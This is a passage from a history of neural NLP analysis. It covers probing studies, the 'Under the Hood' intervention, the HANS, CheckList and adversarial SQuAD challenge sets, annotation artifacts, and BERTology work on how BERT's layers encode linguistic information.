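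Others designed networks to be easier to understand. In *An Operation Sequence Model for Explainable Neural Machine Translation*, Stahlberg, Saunders and Byrne (2018) trained a translation system to produce a list of operations, where an ordinary system produces only the translated words. The system moves through the source sentence from left to right, writing target words as it goes. When the word order differs between the languages, it sets markers in the translation and jumps between them. The output records which source word each target word belongs to. Its BLEU scores were higher than an ordinary system's for Japanese–English and Portuguese–English, and within half a point for Spanish–English.

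A readable component is of little use if the network can work without it. Yiding Hao and colleagues examined networks with an added stack, a memory from which a program can take only the most recent item. Researchers can watch the stack fill and empty, but the network made little use of it when the rest of the network was an LSTM. Alishahi and colleagues concluded that designers must ensure a model cannot bypass the part they added.

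The theme of linguistics and formal languages included experiments on artificial strings, as in Elman's time. In *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars*, Sennhauser and Berwick (2018) tested LSTMs on strings with two kinds of bracket. In "( [ ] )" the square bracket must close before the round one, so a program has to remember the order of the open brackets. This is a simple form of the nesting found in sentences with embedded clauses. The LSTMs needed memory that grew exponentially with the length of the string and the depth of nesting, although far less would have been enough, and they generalised poorly to longer strings. Sennhauser and Berwick concluded that LSTMs do not learn the underlying rules and owe their practical success to approximations.

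In his keynote, Goldberg discussed a subtler result by Gail Weiss and colleagues about counting. To recognise strings of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s, a network can add 1 to a memory cell for every *a*, subtract 1 for every *b*, and check for zero at the end. An LSTM can do this because its cells have no upper limit. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, keeps its memory values between −1 and 1, so a long count would need ever finer fractions, which real computers cannot store. Recurrent networks with unlimited precision can in theory compute anything a computer can, but the two designs differ in practice, although engineers had usually treated them as roughly interchangeable.

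Alishahi and colleagues argued that if a network fails to learn a pattern from plentiful artificial data, there is some reason to doubt that it will learn the pattern from real language. They considered success with artificial data weaker evidence, because the sentences that distinguish the right rule from a wrong one may be rare in real text.

The remaining theme was decoding information from a network's representations, mostly with probes. In one contribution, Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman warned that probes could do quite well even on networks with random weights, a point that became important in later disputes. The best paper also belonged to this theme.

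### Finding where agreement goes wrong, and repairing it

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) ran a four-stage experiment to find where a language model stores the subject's grammatical number until the verb appears. They used the English model from Gulordava's group, a two-layer LSTM with 650 hidden units per layer.

They began by running 1,000 Wikipedia sentences, each with five words between subject and verb, through the frozen model. At every word they saved five vectors from each of the two layers: the hidden state, the memory cell and the three gates. They trained a separate probe on each of these ten components to predict whether the main verb would be singular or plural, then tested the probes separately on sentences where the language model had preferred the right verb form and sentences where it had preferred the wrong one. On the second layer's memory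 cell, the probe averaged 91% accuracy in the first group and 65% in the second, compared with 76% and 58% on the first layer's memory cell. Number was therefore easiest to decode from the second layer, and much harder to decode when the model was about to prefer the wrong verb form.

Next, Giulianelli and colleagues looked for where the information is lost. They chose sentences with the subject at position 0, an attractor (a noun of the opposite number) at position 3 and the verb at position 6. This time they trained a separate probe for each position and tested it at all the others, a technique from neuroscience, to see whether the network stores number in the same way throughout the sentence. Probes trained at positions 1 to 5 worked well on one another's data, but those trained at the subject and at the verb transferred poorly. They inferred that the network first encodes number in a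 short-lived form tied to the noun, then converts it into a more stable form that it carries to the verb.

In the sentences that the model got wrong, the probes' accuracy fell below chance after the attractor. Giulianelli and colleagues interpreted this as a loss of the information, but with only two possible answers, a probe that is consistently wrong is still detecting some information. If the low figures are not just noise from a small test set, the probes were probably detecting the attractor's number. Accuracy in these sentences was already lower at positions 0 and 1, before the attractor appeared, so part of the error seems to have started with a poor encoding of the subject.

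This told them where to intervene. In the third stage, they stopped the network just after the subject, applied the probes to the hidden states and memory cells of both layers, and shifted those vectors slightly so that the probes' predictions moved towards the correct answer. If $a$ is one of these vectors and $L$ is the probe's error, the new vector is

$$a' = a - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}, \qquad \eta = 0.5$$

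For a logistic regression probe with weights $w$ and log loss, this becomes $a' = a + 0.5\,(y - p)\,w$, where $p$ is the probe's probability of "plural" and $y$ is 1 for plural and 0 for singular. If the verb should be plural and $p$ is 0.3, the shift is $0.35\,w$, a step in the direction that raises the probe's probability of "plural". If the probe is already confident and correct, the shift is close to zero.

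The network then read the rest of the sentence without further interference, and the researchers repeated the agreement test of Gulordava's group.

| Accuracy | Published by Gulordava's group | Replication | With the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 original sentences | 81.0% | 78.1% | 85.4% |
| 369 nonsense sentences | 74.1% | 70.7% | 75.6% |

Their replication exactly matched the output of the code that Gulordava's group had released, but it scored slightly below the published results, and they could not explain why.

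One example shows how small the change was. For "An official estimate issued in 2003", the unaltered model gave the wrong verb form *suggest* a slightly higher probability than *suggests*, with scores of −5.70 and −5.75. After the shift, *suggest* fell to −6.44 and *suggests* rose to −5.69, while the scores of the words in between barely changed. Probes also detected grammatical number more easily at later positions, including in the gates, which the researchers had not altered directly.

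This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy alone. A probe can find a pattern that the network ignores, but shifting the vector along such a pattern should not change the choice of verb. The evidence is still modest. On the original sentences, the rise from 78.1% to 85.4% is three more correct answers out of 41. The nonsense sentences provide stronger evidence, with a net gain of 18 correct answers out of 369. A comparison with equally large shifts in random directions would have strengthened the case, but the paper reports none.

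Giulianelli and colleagues also claimed that their method can improve a model's performance, but this is true only in a limited sense, because the shift requires knowing in advance whether the verb should be singular or plural. The method did suggest a way to overcome the main weakness of probing, because it tests what a network uses.

### A survey of the field and its gaps

By the end of 2018, the literature had grown too large to describe paper by paper. Belinkov and Glass published a survey of it in TACL in 2019 and sorted the studies in online tables. The largest part of the survey covers what linguistic information neural networks capture, and classifies studies by their method, the linguistic property they look for, and the part of the network they examine. Other parts cover visualisation, challenge sets (collections of test sentences chosen for particular difficulties), adversarial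 examples, and explanations of individual predictions.

Adversarial examples show why methods from computer vision did not carry over easily. The aim is to find the smallest change to an input $x$ that makes a model $f$ change its answer:

$$\min_{x'} \lVert x - x' \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x') \neq f(x)$$

One can change each pixel of an image by a tiny amount and use derivatives to find the best direction, but words are discrete, so a sentence can't be changed as gradually. Readers usually notice when one word replaces another, and there is no obvious measure of the distance between two sentences. Researchers therefore imitated typing errors, swapped in synonyms, or changed the word vectors and looked for the nearest real word.

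Belinkov and Glass wrote that probing had become standard without a theoretical foundation, and without enough evidence linking the probe's task to the model's own. They cited a study by Eva Vanmassenhove and colleagues in which a classifier could read the tense of a sentence from a translation system's vectors about 90% of the time, although only 79% of the translations had the right tense. Ondřej Cífka and Ondřej Bojar had found that translation systems with higher BLEU scores tended to do worse on tests of their sentence vectors. The survey concluded that most probing studies measured correlation and that a measure of causation was missing. Belinkov and Glass credited Giulianelli's group with some progress here but objected that it had not reported the effect on the model's overall quality. This objection is not quite fair, because the group did compare word predictions with and without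 the shift on a small set of sentences and reported no strong differences, though the paper prints figures for only one of those sentences.

Researchers also did little to evaluate the methods themselves. They often supported a visualisation with a few convincing examples, and only a handful had asked people to rate the results. Alishahi and colleagues thought that even such ratings could mislead, because an explanation may seem to a person like a good reason for a decision without being what caused the model to make it. They called agreeing on how to evaluate analysis methods a major challenge for the immediate future, and also asked for common datasets and shared tasks.

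Belinkov and Glass wanted more work on explaining individual predictions, which they linked to public demand for accountable algorithms. They also asked for challenge sets on more tasks, since most existing ones tested either translation or inference between sentences. And they criticised the dominance of English, especially in challenge sets outside machine translation. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Tyers, 2018), from the Brussels workshop, suggests that this dominance can affect conclusions as well as coverage. It repeated the agreement experiments in Basque, whose grammar differs from that of English in many ways. The networks did worse than the English results had suggested they would, and tentative evidence from probes suggested that they relied on nearby cues instead of sentence structure. Alishahi and colleagues raised the possibility that the popular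 architectures happen to suit English better than other languages, though many other things differ between the two experiments.

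## Test sets that showed what benchmark scores hid, 2017 to 2020

The training and test examples of an NLP benchmark usually come from the same source, so an accidental regularity in the training examples, such as a word that tends to go with one answer, also appears in the test examples. A model can raise its score by learning that regularity, and the score alone doesn't distinguish this from understanding the text. Between 2017 and 2020, several groups built test sets that could distinguish the two. As with the agreement test, they evaluated models only by their outputs, but they focused on the benchmarks where neural networks seemed to be approaching human performance.

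### A misleading sentence at the end of the paragraph

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) has 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, and every answer is a stretch of text from the paragraph. The usual score, F1, measures how far the words of a system's answer overlap with those of the correct one. By mid-2017 the best system scored 84.7% and people scored 91.2%. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, suspected that systems got this far largely by looking for a sentence that shared words with the question. They therefore added such a sentence to the end of each paragraph. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", the procedure had four steps:

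1. Change the question so that it concerns something else. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have crowd workers correct the grammar and discard any sentence that contradicts the right answer.

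Jia and Liang tested sixteen published systems on 1,000 questions. In the milder test, they added one approved sentence, chosen at random. In the harsher test, they tried every approved sentence for a question and counted the system's worst answer.

| Average F1 | Original paragraph | Random added sentence | Worst added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen systems | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

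The harsher test exaggerates the effect somewhat, because several attempts give more chances to make a mistake. The random sentence gives a fairer comparison, and it lowered people's scores by 3.4 points and the systems' scores by almost 29. On the harsher test, the four systems that Jia and Liang studied most closely took their answer from the added sentence in 96.6% of their errors, compared with 27.3% for people.

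These reading systems failed to react to a change that mattered, the replacement of ABC with NBC. Adversarial examples in image recognition usually expose the opposite fault, in which a network reacts to a change that makes no difference. The four systems that Jia and Liang examined in detail were more likely to answer correctly despite the added sentence if the original paragraph contained an exact phrase from the question, which also suggests that they relied on matching words.

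### Labels that half the input gives away

In natural language inference (NLI), a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The two largest datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, came from crowd workers who read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. For the SNLI premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", a worker wrote "There are at least three people on a loading dock" as the entailed hypothesis and "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" as the contradiction.

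Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Inference requires the premise, so the classifier should have done little better than the roughly 35% accuracy of always choosing the most frequent label. It reached 67.0% on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI.

The workers had left clues, which the researchers called annotation artifacts. Words such as *nobody*, *never* and *nothing* pointed to contradiction, as did *sleeping*, which contradicts almost any activity in a photo caption. Generic words such as *animal* and *outdoors* pointed to entailment. Both occur in the sample hypothesis in SNLI's instructions, "There are animals outdoors", which may have prompted workers to use them. Neutral hypotheses also tended to be longer.

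Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, independently ran the same experiment on ten datasets. To find giveaway words, they estimated the probability of a label $l$ given a word $w$ in the hypothesis:

$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, l)}{\text{count}(w)}$$

If *nobody* occurred in 100 hypotheses and 90 of them were contradictions (made-up numbers), the estimated probability of contradiction given that word would be 0.9, and a classifier could usually predict the label from the word alone. Poliak and colleagues trained a network on hypotheses only, and it did better than always guessing the most frequent label on six of ten datasets. The gains were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, where people had been asked to write the hypotheses. On one dataset that a program had generated from older annotations, the network scored 86.6%,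 above the best published result of 80.6% for systems that used both sentences. Poliak and colleagues recommended that researchers report a hypothesis-only baseline whenever they test models on SNLI or MultiNLI.

To investigate whether full models use the clues that their hypothesis-only classifier had found, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into examples that the classifier got right ("easy") and wrong ("hard"), then retested three leading models. The best scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The drop supports this, though the hard examples may be harder for other reasons as well. The models must also have drawn on the premise, since a model that used only the classifier's clues would get nearly all the hard examples wrong.

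*Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) instead removed the premise only at test time. BERT and two similar transformers fell to about 35% on MultiNLI, the score from always choosing the most frequent label, while one LSTM model kept 45%. The transformers' lower scores don't necessarily mean that they rely less on clues in the hypothesis, because a model trained on pairs may respond to a missing premise by giving the same label every time, whatever clues it uses on normal pairs.

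### HANS and three shallow rules

Gururangan and colleagues had noticed that 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses used only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, asked whether models had turned this pattern into a rule. They built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) around three heuristics, or rules of thumb:

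- The lexical overlap heuristic treats a hypothesis as entailed if all its words occur in the premise.
- The subsequence heuristic does so if the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. It wrongly accepts "The actor danced" after "The doctor near the actor danced".
- The constituent heuristic does so if the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. It wrongly accepts "The artist slept" after "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

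One item for lexical overlap works like this:

- Premise: "The doctor was paid by the actor."
- Hypothesis: "The doctor paid the actor."
- Answer by the heuristic: entailment, because *the*, *doctor*, *paid* and *actor* all occur in the premise.
- Right answer: non-entailment, because in the premise it is the actor who pays.

Training on MultiNLI does little to steer a model away from the lexical overlap heuristic, because 2,158 training examples support the heuristic and only 261 contradict it. In 133 of those 261, only the premise contains a negation, so a model could classify them correctly by learning another shortcut based on negation.

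McCoy and colleagues wrote ten templates for each heuristic, five where it gives the right answer and five where it doesn't, and generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template. They chose vocabulary that kept every sentence plausible, so a model couldn't reject a hypothesis just for being odd. They then trained four models on MultiNLI: one that ignores word order, a kind of LSTM, one that builds sentence vectors along a parse tree, and BERT. Chance accuracy on HANS is 50%.

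| Accuracy | MultiNLI | HANS, heuristic right | HANS, overlap wrong | HANS, subsequence wrong | HANS, constituent wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No word order | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| LSTM | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Parse tree | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

The models answered "entailment" almost every time. Scores this far below chance are more informative than scores near it, because a model guessing at random would get about half the items right. Crowd workers also found HANS difficult, averaging 76%, although the same population had scored 92% on MultiNLI in an earlier study. Three linguists averaged 97%. The crowd workers did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed items, so the heuristics probably don't explain their mistakes.

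BERT got 39% of one type of overlap item right (for example, whether "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" implies "The actor saw the doctor") and none of the items that swap subject and object. Yet Yoav Goldberg had found that the same version of BERT did well on subject-verb agreement, which requires some ability to tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues inferred that BERT probably had the grammatical information but had not learned from MultiNLI how to use it for inference.

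### BERT and the word "not"

BERT's score on another task seemed implausibly high. Ivan Habernal and colleagues introduced the task in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017). Given a claim and a reason, a system has to choose which of two possible warrants, or unstated assumptions, connects the reason to the claim. In one example, the claim is "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason is "People can choose not to use Google". The correct warrant is "Other search engines don't redirect to Google". The alternative, "All other search engines redirect to Google", would support the opposite claim. Choosing correctly seems to require knowledge of search engines and monopolies. All but one of the systems in a 2018 competition scored 60% or less.

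Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, trained BERT on the task's 1,210 training examples. The best of 20 runs reached 77%, three points below the average for people without training in the task. They suspected cue words, and defined three quantities for a cue $k$ in a dataset of $n$ items:

- applicability $\alpha_k$, the number of items where the cue occurs in one warrant only
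- productivity $\pi_k$, the share of those items where it occurs in the correct warrant
- coverage $\xi_k = \alpha_k / n$

For *not*, coverage was 64% and productivity 61%. A program that chose the warrant with *not*, and guessed when both or neither had it, would be right about 57% of the time ($0.64 \times 0.61 + 0.36 \times 0.5$). On the test items alone this falls to about 52%, so *not* alone cannot account for BERT's score. Niven and Kao found many other cues, including *is*, *do* and *are*. When they trained BERT on only the warrants, without the claim or the reason, its best run reached 71%.

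They then removed the cues by adding a copy of every test item with the claim negated. When the claim becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", the other warrant is the correct one. Each pair of warrants now occurs twice with opposite answers, so any fixed rule that looks only at the warrants scores exactly 50%. BERT's best run fell to 53% and its average to 50%.

Niven and Kao concluded that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension". The mirrored test supports this well for a BERT trained on this dataset. Their claim that cues account for the entire original score also relies on a rough method, adding up differences between the best runs of several experiments. And 1,210 examples full of easy cues gave BERT little chance to learn how arguments work, so the result doesn't show how much it could learn from better data.

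### CheckList

Each of these studies needed a test designed for one task. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proposed a general procedure, CheckList, based on how software engineers test a program without looking at its code. The paper won the best paper award at ACL 2020.

The tester fills in a matrix. Its rows are capabilities that most language tasks require, such as vocabulary, negation, handling names, tracking the order of events, and working out whom a pronoun refers to. Its columns are three types of test:

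- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases with known answers, much like a unit test in software.
- An invariance test changes the input in a way that should leave the output the same, such as replacing one city with another in a complaint about a flight.
- A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should move the output in a known direction. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet about an airline shouldn't make its sentiment more positive.

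The second and third types need no labelled data, because they compare a model's outputs before and after the change. Templates supply the numbers. With five negations, ten positive verbs and twenty nouns, a pattern such as "I didn't love the food" yields 1,000 sentences. This part of the matrix gives failure rates for Google's commercial sentiment service in November 2019:

| Google's service | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional expectation |
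|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 15.0% | 16.2% | 34.6% |
| Names | 0.0% | 20.8% | not applicable |
| Negation | 76.4% | not applicable | not applicable |

On sentences like "The food is not poor", which should not count as negative, Google's sentiment analysis service failed 54.2% of the time, Amazon's 29.4% and Microsoft's 18.8%. When the negation came at the end, as in "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", all three failed at least 90% of the time. Adding a random web link or user name to a tweet changed about a quarter of Amazon's predictions.

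Ribeiro and colleagues selected tests with high failure rates and built many of the sentences from templates, so these rates don't estimate how often the services were wrong for customers. They do show that ordinary accuracy can miss a simple weakness. BERT, trained on film reviews, was right on 91.5% of the benchmark sentences that contained a negation but failed several of the simple negation tests. The benchmark sentences were probably easier because real reviews offer other clues to the writer's opinion. A larger BERT, trained on SQuAD, was given statements such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. It wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time when the woman was the doctor, but wrongly picked the woman only 3.2% of the time when the man was.

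The researchers also spent five hours with the team behind Microsoft's service, which already had its own tests for negation. The team thought of about 30 tests, had time to implement about 20, and discovered many previously unknown bugs. In a separate study, 18 NLP practitioners each spent two hours testing how well BERT could tell whether two questions had the same meaning. Those given CheckList's templates and list of capabilities found an average of 6.2 serious bugs, compared with 2.2 for those without help. The exact ratio is uncertain because each group had six people, who rated the severity of their own findings, though another person's ratings gave nearly the same totals.

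### Faults of the data and faults of the model

A model may fail a challenge set because its training data never showed it what to do, or because it is unable to learn the skill. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed a way to tell which. They took a model trained on the original dataset, fine-tuned it briefly on examples from the challenge set, and tested it again on both. If the model then does well on both, the original data probably had a gap. If its scores don't change, the weakness probably lies in the model.

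They applied this to inference tests by Aakanksha Naik and colleagues. One of these adds the empty phrase "and true is true" to each hypothesis, which disrupts models that count shared words. After further training on 100 such examples, an LSTM-based model had closed over 90% of the gap and still did well on the original data. Further training hardly helped with spelling errors, even when the model took individual letters as input.

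However, a model can close the gap without learning the skill being tested. The same model closed it on a numerical reasoning test after training on 100 examples, which is too few to learn arithmetic, and its accuracy on MultiNLI dropped. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could solve more than 80% of that numerical test. One rule relied on the phrases "more than" and "less than", which nearly always appeared with the neutral label.

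Jia and Liang had run into the same problem with their reading test. When they retrained a system on paragraphs with added sentences, its F1 on the harsher test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then moved the added sentence to the beginning of the paragraph and used different fake answers, and the retrained system scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake answers.

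The evidence from HANS is more favourable to the models. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MultiNLI, about 8% of its size, and both BERT and the LSTM then scored about 100% on every part of HANS. The model without word order still got only 26% of the misleading overlap items right, as expected, because it can't tell who paid whom. The original failure of BERT and the LSTM therefore owed much to their training data. Some of what BERT learned carried over to a different test set of comparisons between people or animals, where its accuracy rose from 28% to 73% on short misleading pairs, but only from 26% to 33% on long pairs.

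*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) used far fewer examples, at most 1,215. Adding sentences with subject and object exchanged raised BERT's accuracy on HANS's swapped items to 100% and left its MultiNLI score unchanged. The gain barely carried over to misleading passives like the worked item above, where accuracy reached only 13%. Training on passive sentences gave 1% on those items.

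Better pre-training also helped unevenly. RoBERTa, a BERT variant trained on more text, failed 7.2% of CheckList's sentences with a negation at the end, compared with BERT's 84.8%. But in the question-pair tests, RoBERTa never treated becoming "more optimistic" and becoming "less pessimistic" as equivalent, while BERT did so about 30% of the time.

### The tests in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use HANS, mostly to study how fine-tuned models pick up shortcuts. In *UNMASK* (2026), ordinary BERT scored 84.6% on MultiNLI but 9.5% on the HANS items where word overlap is misleading. The paper's method for finding and counteracting shortcuts raised the second score to 54.3%, though results varied widely between runs. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) describes HANS as still challenging after fine-tuning and reports that its baseline models answered "entailment" on 94.7% of the items. *Does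 Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) uses HANS to test Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, for the same weakness. These models are small or old by current standards, so their scores are weak evidence about the largest systems of 2026.

MultiNLI itself provides indirect evidence about newer models. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) deleted every noun from the test sentences and measured how much of a model's performance above chance remained. A fine-tuned RoBERTa kept 72%, GPT-4o 56%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49% and Mistral Large 3 36%. The newer models therefore depended more on the nouns, as a reader would, but some still kept about half of their above-chance performance. Not all of that comes from shortcuts, because the remaining words can legitimately support some inferences. On RTE, an older inference dataset, GPT-4o depended less on the nouns than RoBERTa did, keeping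 48% to RoBERTa's 19%.

Word overlap may also still affect scores. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tended to do worse on inferences involving metaphor when the premise and hypothesis had less wording in common. Scores also tended to be lower for longer sentences, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of overlap.

Separating results by the correct answer, which made the HANS failures plain, is still useful. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested 29 models on yes-or-no questions about words such as *probably*. One small model, Qwen3:0.6B, scored 54.8% overall, but it got 99.7% right in one group of questions whose answer was "yes" and 3.0% right in one group whose answer was "no".

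## BERT becomes the common object of study, 2018 to 2020

Google released BERT in October 2018 and let anyone download the trained network. Unlike a conventional language model, BERT learns by predicting hidden words in a passage from the words on both sides. It also learns to tell whether one passage followed another in the original text. The base version has 110 million parameters and 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, and the large version has 24 layers. Google trained both versions on 3.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English.

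Fine-tuned versions of BERT soon led the rankings on SQuAD and on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, but *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva et al., 2019) describes the mechanisms behind this performance as still unclear. By 2020 the effort to find them was called BERTology, and Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) surveyed more than 150 studies in *A Primer in BERTology*. They point out that the transformer's design owes little to ideas about human cognition, so it is little help in predicting what such a network will learn. The model's size also made it hard to retrain with one part changed, which left researchers to examine the finished network.

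Nearly everyone examined BERT. Before its release, many groups had trained their own LSTMs, so their results could differ simply because their networks did. With BERT, everyone could study the same weights, and anyone who doubted a claim about the tenth head of the eighth layer, for example, could download the model and check. But a pattern that many groups confirm in the same weights may still be an accident of one training run.

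### A classical pipeline in the layers

Traditional NLP systems tag parts of speech, then parse the sentence, then label who did what to whom, and finally work out which phrases refer to the same thing (coreference). *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) tested whether BERT's layers follow the same order.

Tenney and colleagues used their method, edge probing, to put eight tasks into one format. The probe receives one or two spans of words and has to choose a label. For the spans "saw" and "the doctor" in "The actor saw the doctor", the correct label marks the doctor as the one seen. The probe gets only the vectors of the words inside the spans, so any information about the rest of the sentence must have reached those vectors through BERT, whose weights stay frozen.

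They located the information in two ways. In the first, the probe for a task $\tau$ works on a weighted mixture of all the layers:

$$h_{i,\tau} = \gamma_\tau \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\tau^{(\ell)} h_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad s_\tau = \mathrm{softmax}(a_\tau)$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the vector of word $i$ at layer $\ell$, and layer 0 holds the word vectors before any context is added. The softmax makes the weights $s_\tau^{(\ell)}$ positive and sum to 1. Training fits $a_\tau$ and the scaling factor $\gamma_\tau$ together with the probe. The weighted average $\sum_\ell \ell\, s_\tau^{(\ell)}$, called the "center of gravity", shows how deep the most useful layers are.

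For the other measure, the researchers trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. If $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ is the gain in F1 from adding layer $\ell$, the expected layer is

$$\bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

In a hypothetical three-layer network, the tagging score rises from 60 to 80, 90 and 95 as each layer is added. The gains are 20, 10 and 5, so the expected layer is $(1 \times 20 + 2 \times 10 + 3 \times 5)/35$, or about 1.6. If a coreference score rose by 5, 10 and 20 instead, its expected layer would be about 2.4.

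In BERT-large, part-of-speech tags came earliest in the network, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. BERT-base showed the same general order at about the same relative depths. Syntactic information was concentrated in a few layers, while semantic information was spread over most of the network. The paper's abstract also places named entities between parsing and semantic roles, but this placement fits the results less well because the probes got many entities right with only the first layer.

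The two measures gave considerably different results. For many tasks the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, but the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attributed the early gains to examples whose labels a probe can predict from shallow statistics. If so, a task's expected layer depends partly on how many easy examples its dataset contains, and a difference between two tasks' expected layers need not mean that BERT handles one task before the other.

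Individual sentences often did not follow this order. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", probes on the early layers labelled *Toronto* as a place. Probes on later layers identified it as the thing being "smoked" (beaten), and the entity label changed to an organisation, the sports team. The researchers had chosen ambiguous sentences to find such cases, since 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0. They called the work exploratory and noted the usual limits of probing.

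### What became of the pipeline claim

The evidence for this order was mixed, but other researchers soon treated it as established. *CxGBERT* (2020), for example, credits probing with showing that BERT captures the entire classical pipeline. In 2019 Nelson Liu and colleagues found that parts of speech and short phrases were easiest to decode from the middle layers of both sizes of BERT, although a pipeline should have them near the bottom. Ganesh Jawahar and colleagues put surface features in the lower layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. Rogers and colleagues found that conclusion surprising, because only one of the semantic tasks in that study peaked at the last layer and three peaked around the middle. The studies used different probing tasks, so their results are hard to reconcile.

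*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) tested a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one on four tasks. It found roughly the same order of tasks across the layers as earlier work had, although the most informative layers were lower in the multilingual model. For part-of-speech tagging, it also found that the information was more spread out across layers than the single best layer suggests. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) extended the comparison to BERT's close relatives and found that they don't all encode linguistic knowledge in the same layers.

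Jingcheng Niu and colleagues responded to Tenney's group in 2022 with "Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?". Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, cite it for a looser view, in which representations change gradually with depth and the stages overlap. They reviewed 56 probing studies that report where syntax is easiest to find. The most common answer was the middle layers, but the studies typically described syntax as stronger there, not as absent elsewhere.

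It is less certain whether any of this holds for current models. *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (2025) criticizes describing modern models as hierarchies of layers when most of the evidence comes from older ones, often BERT, and tests two Llama 3 models instead. The pipeline remains a standard description, and *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) still presents it as well supported. That paper adds that grammatical errors typically register in earlier layers than semantic ones, while violations of common sense often register in no intermediate layer. The idea of a rough order from form to meaning has therefore held up better than the idea of a sequence of separate stages.

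### A parse tree as a set of distances

Edge probing asks about one or two spans at a time. In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning asked whether BERT's vectors contain a sentence's whole parse tree. In a dependency tree, every word except the main one hangs from another word, its governor, and the distance between two words is the number of steps from one to the other along the tree. As *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) explains, their structural probe looks for a single matrix $B$ that makes the geometry of the vectors match those distances:

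$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)^{\top}\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)$$

Training adjusts $B$ to reduce $\sum_{i<j} \lvert \Delta_{ij} - d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 \rvert$ over the sentences of a treebank, where $\Delta_{ij}$ is the distance between words $i$ and $j$ in the annotated tree. The same $B$ applies to every sentence, and it can only stretch, rotate or discard directions.

In the sentence "Keys to cabinets rust", *keys* depends on *rust*, *to* on *keys*, and *cabinets* on *to*, so the tree is a chain. The last column gives made-up predictions for a trained probe.

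| Pair | Positions apart in the sentence | Steps in the tree | Predicted squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| keys, to | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| to, cabinets | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| keys, rust | 3 | 1 | 1.2 |
| to, rust | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| keys, cabinets | 2 | 2 | 2.1 |
| cabinets, rust | 1 | 3 | 2.6 |

To turn the distances into a tree, a standard procedure (Prim's algorithm) starts from any word and keeps adding the closest word not yet in the tree:

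1. Starting from *keys*, the closest word is *to*, at 0.9.
2. The next closest to either of these is *cabinets*, at 1.1 from *to*.
3. Only *rust* is left, and its closest partner is *keys*, at 1.2.

All three links are right. Joining neighbouring words would have linked *cabinets* to *rust*, the mistake behind the agreement errors that Linzen's group studied.

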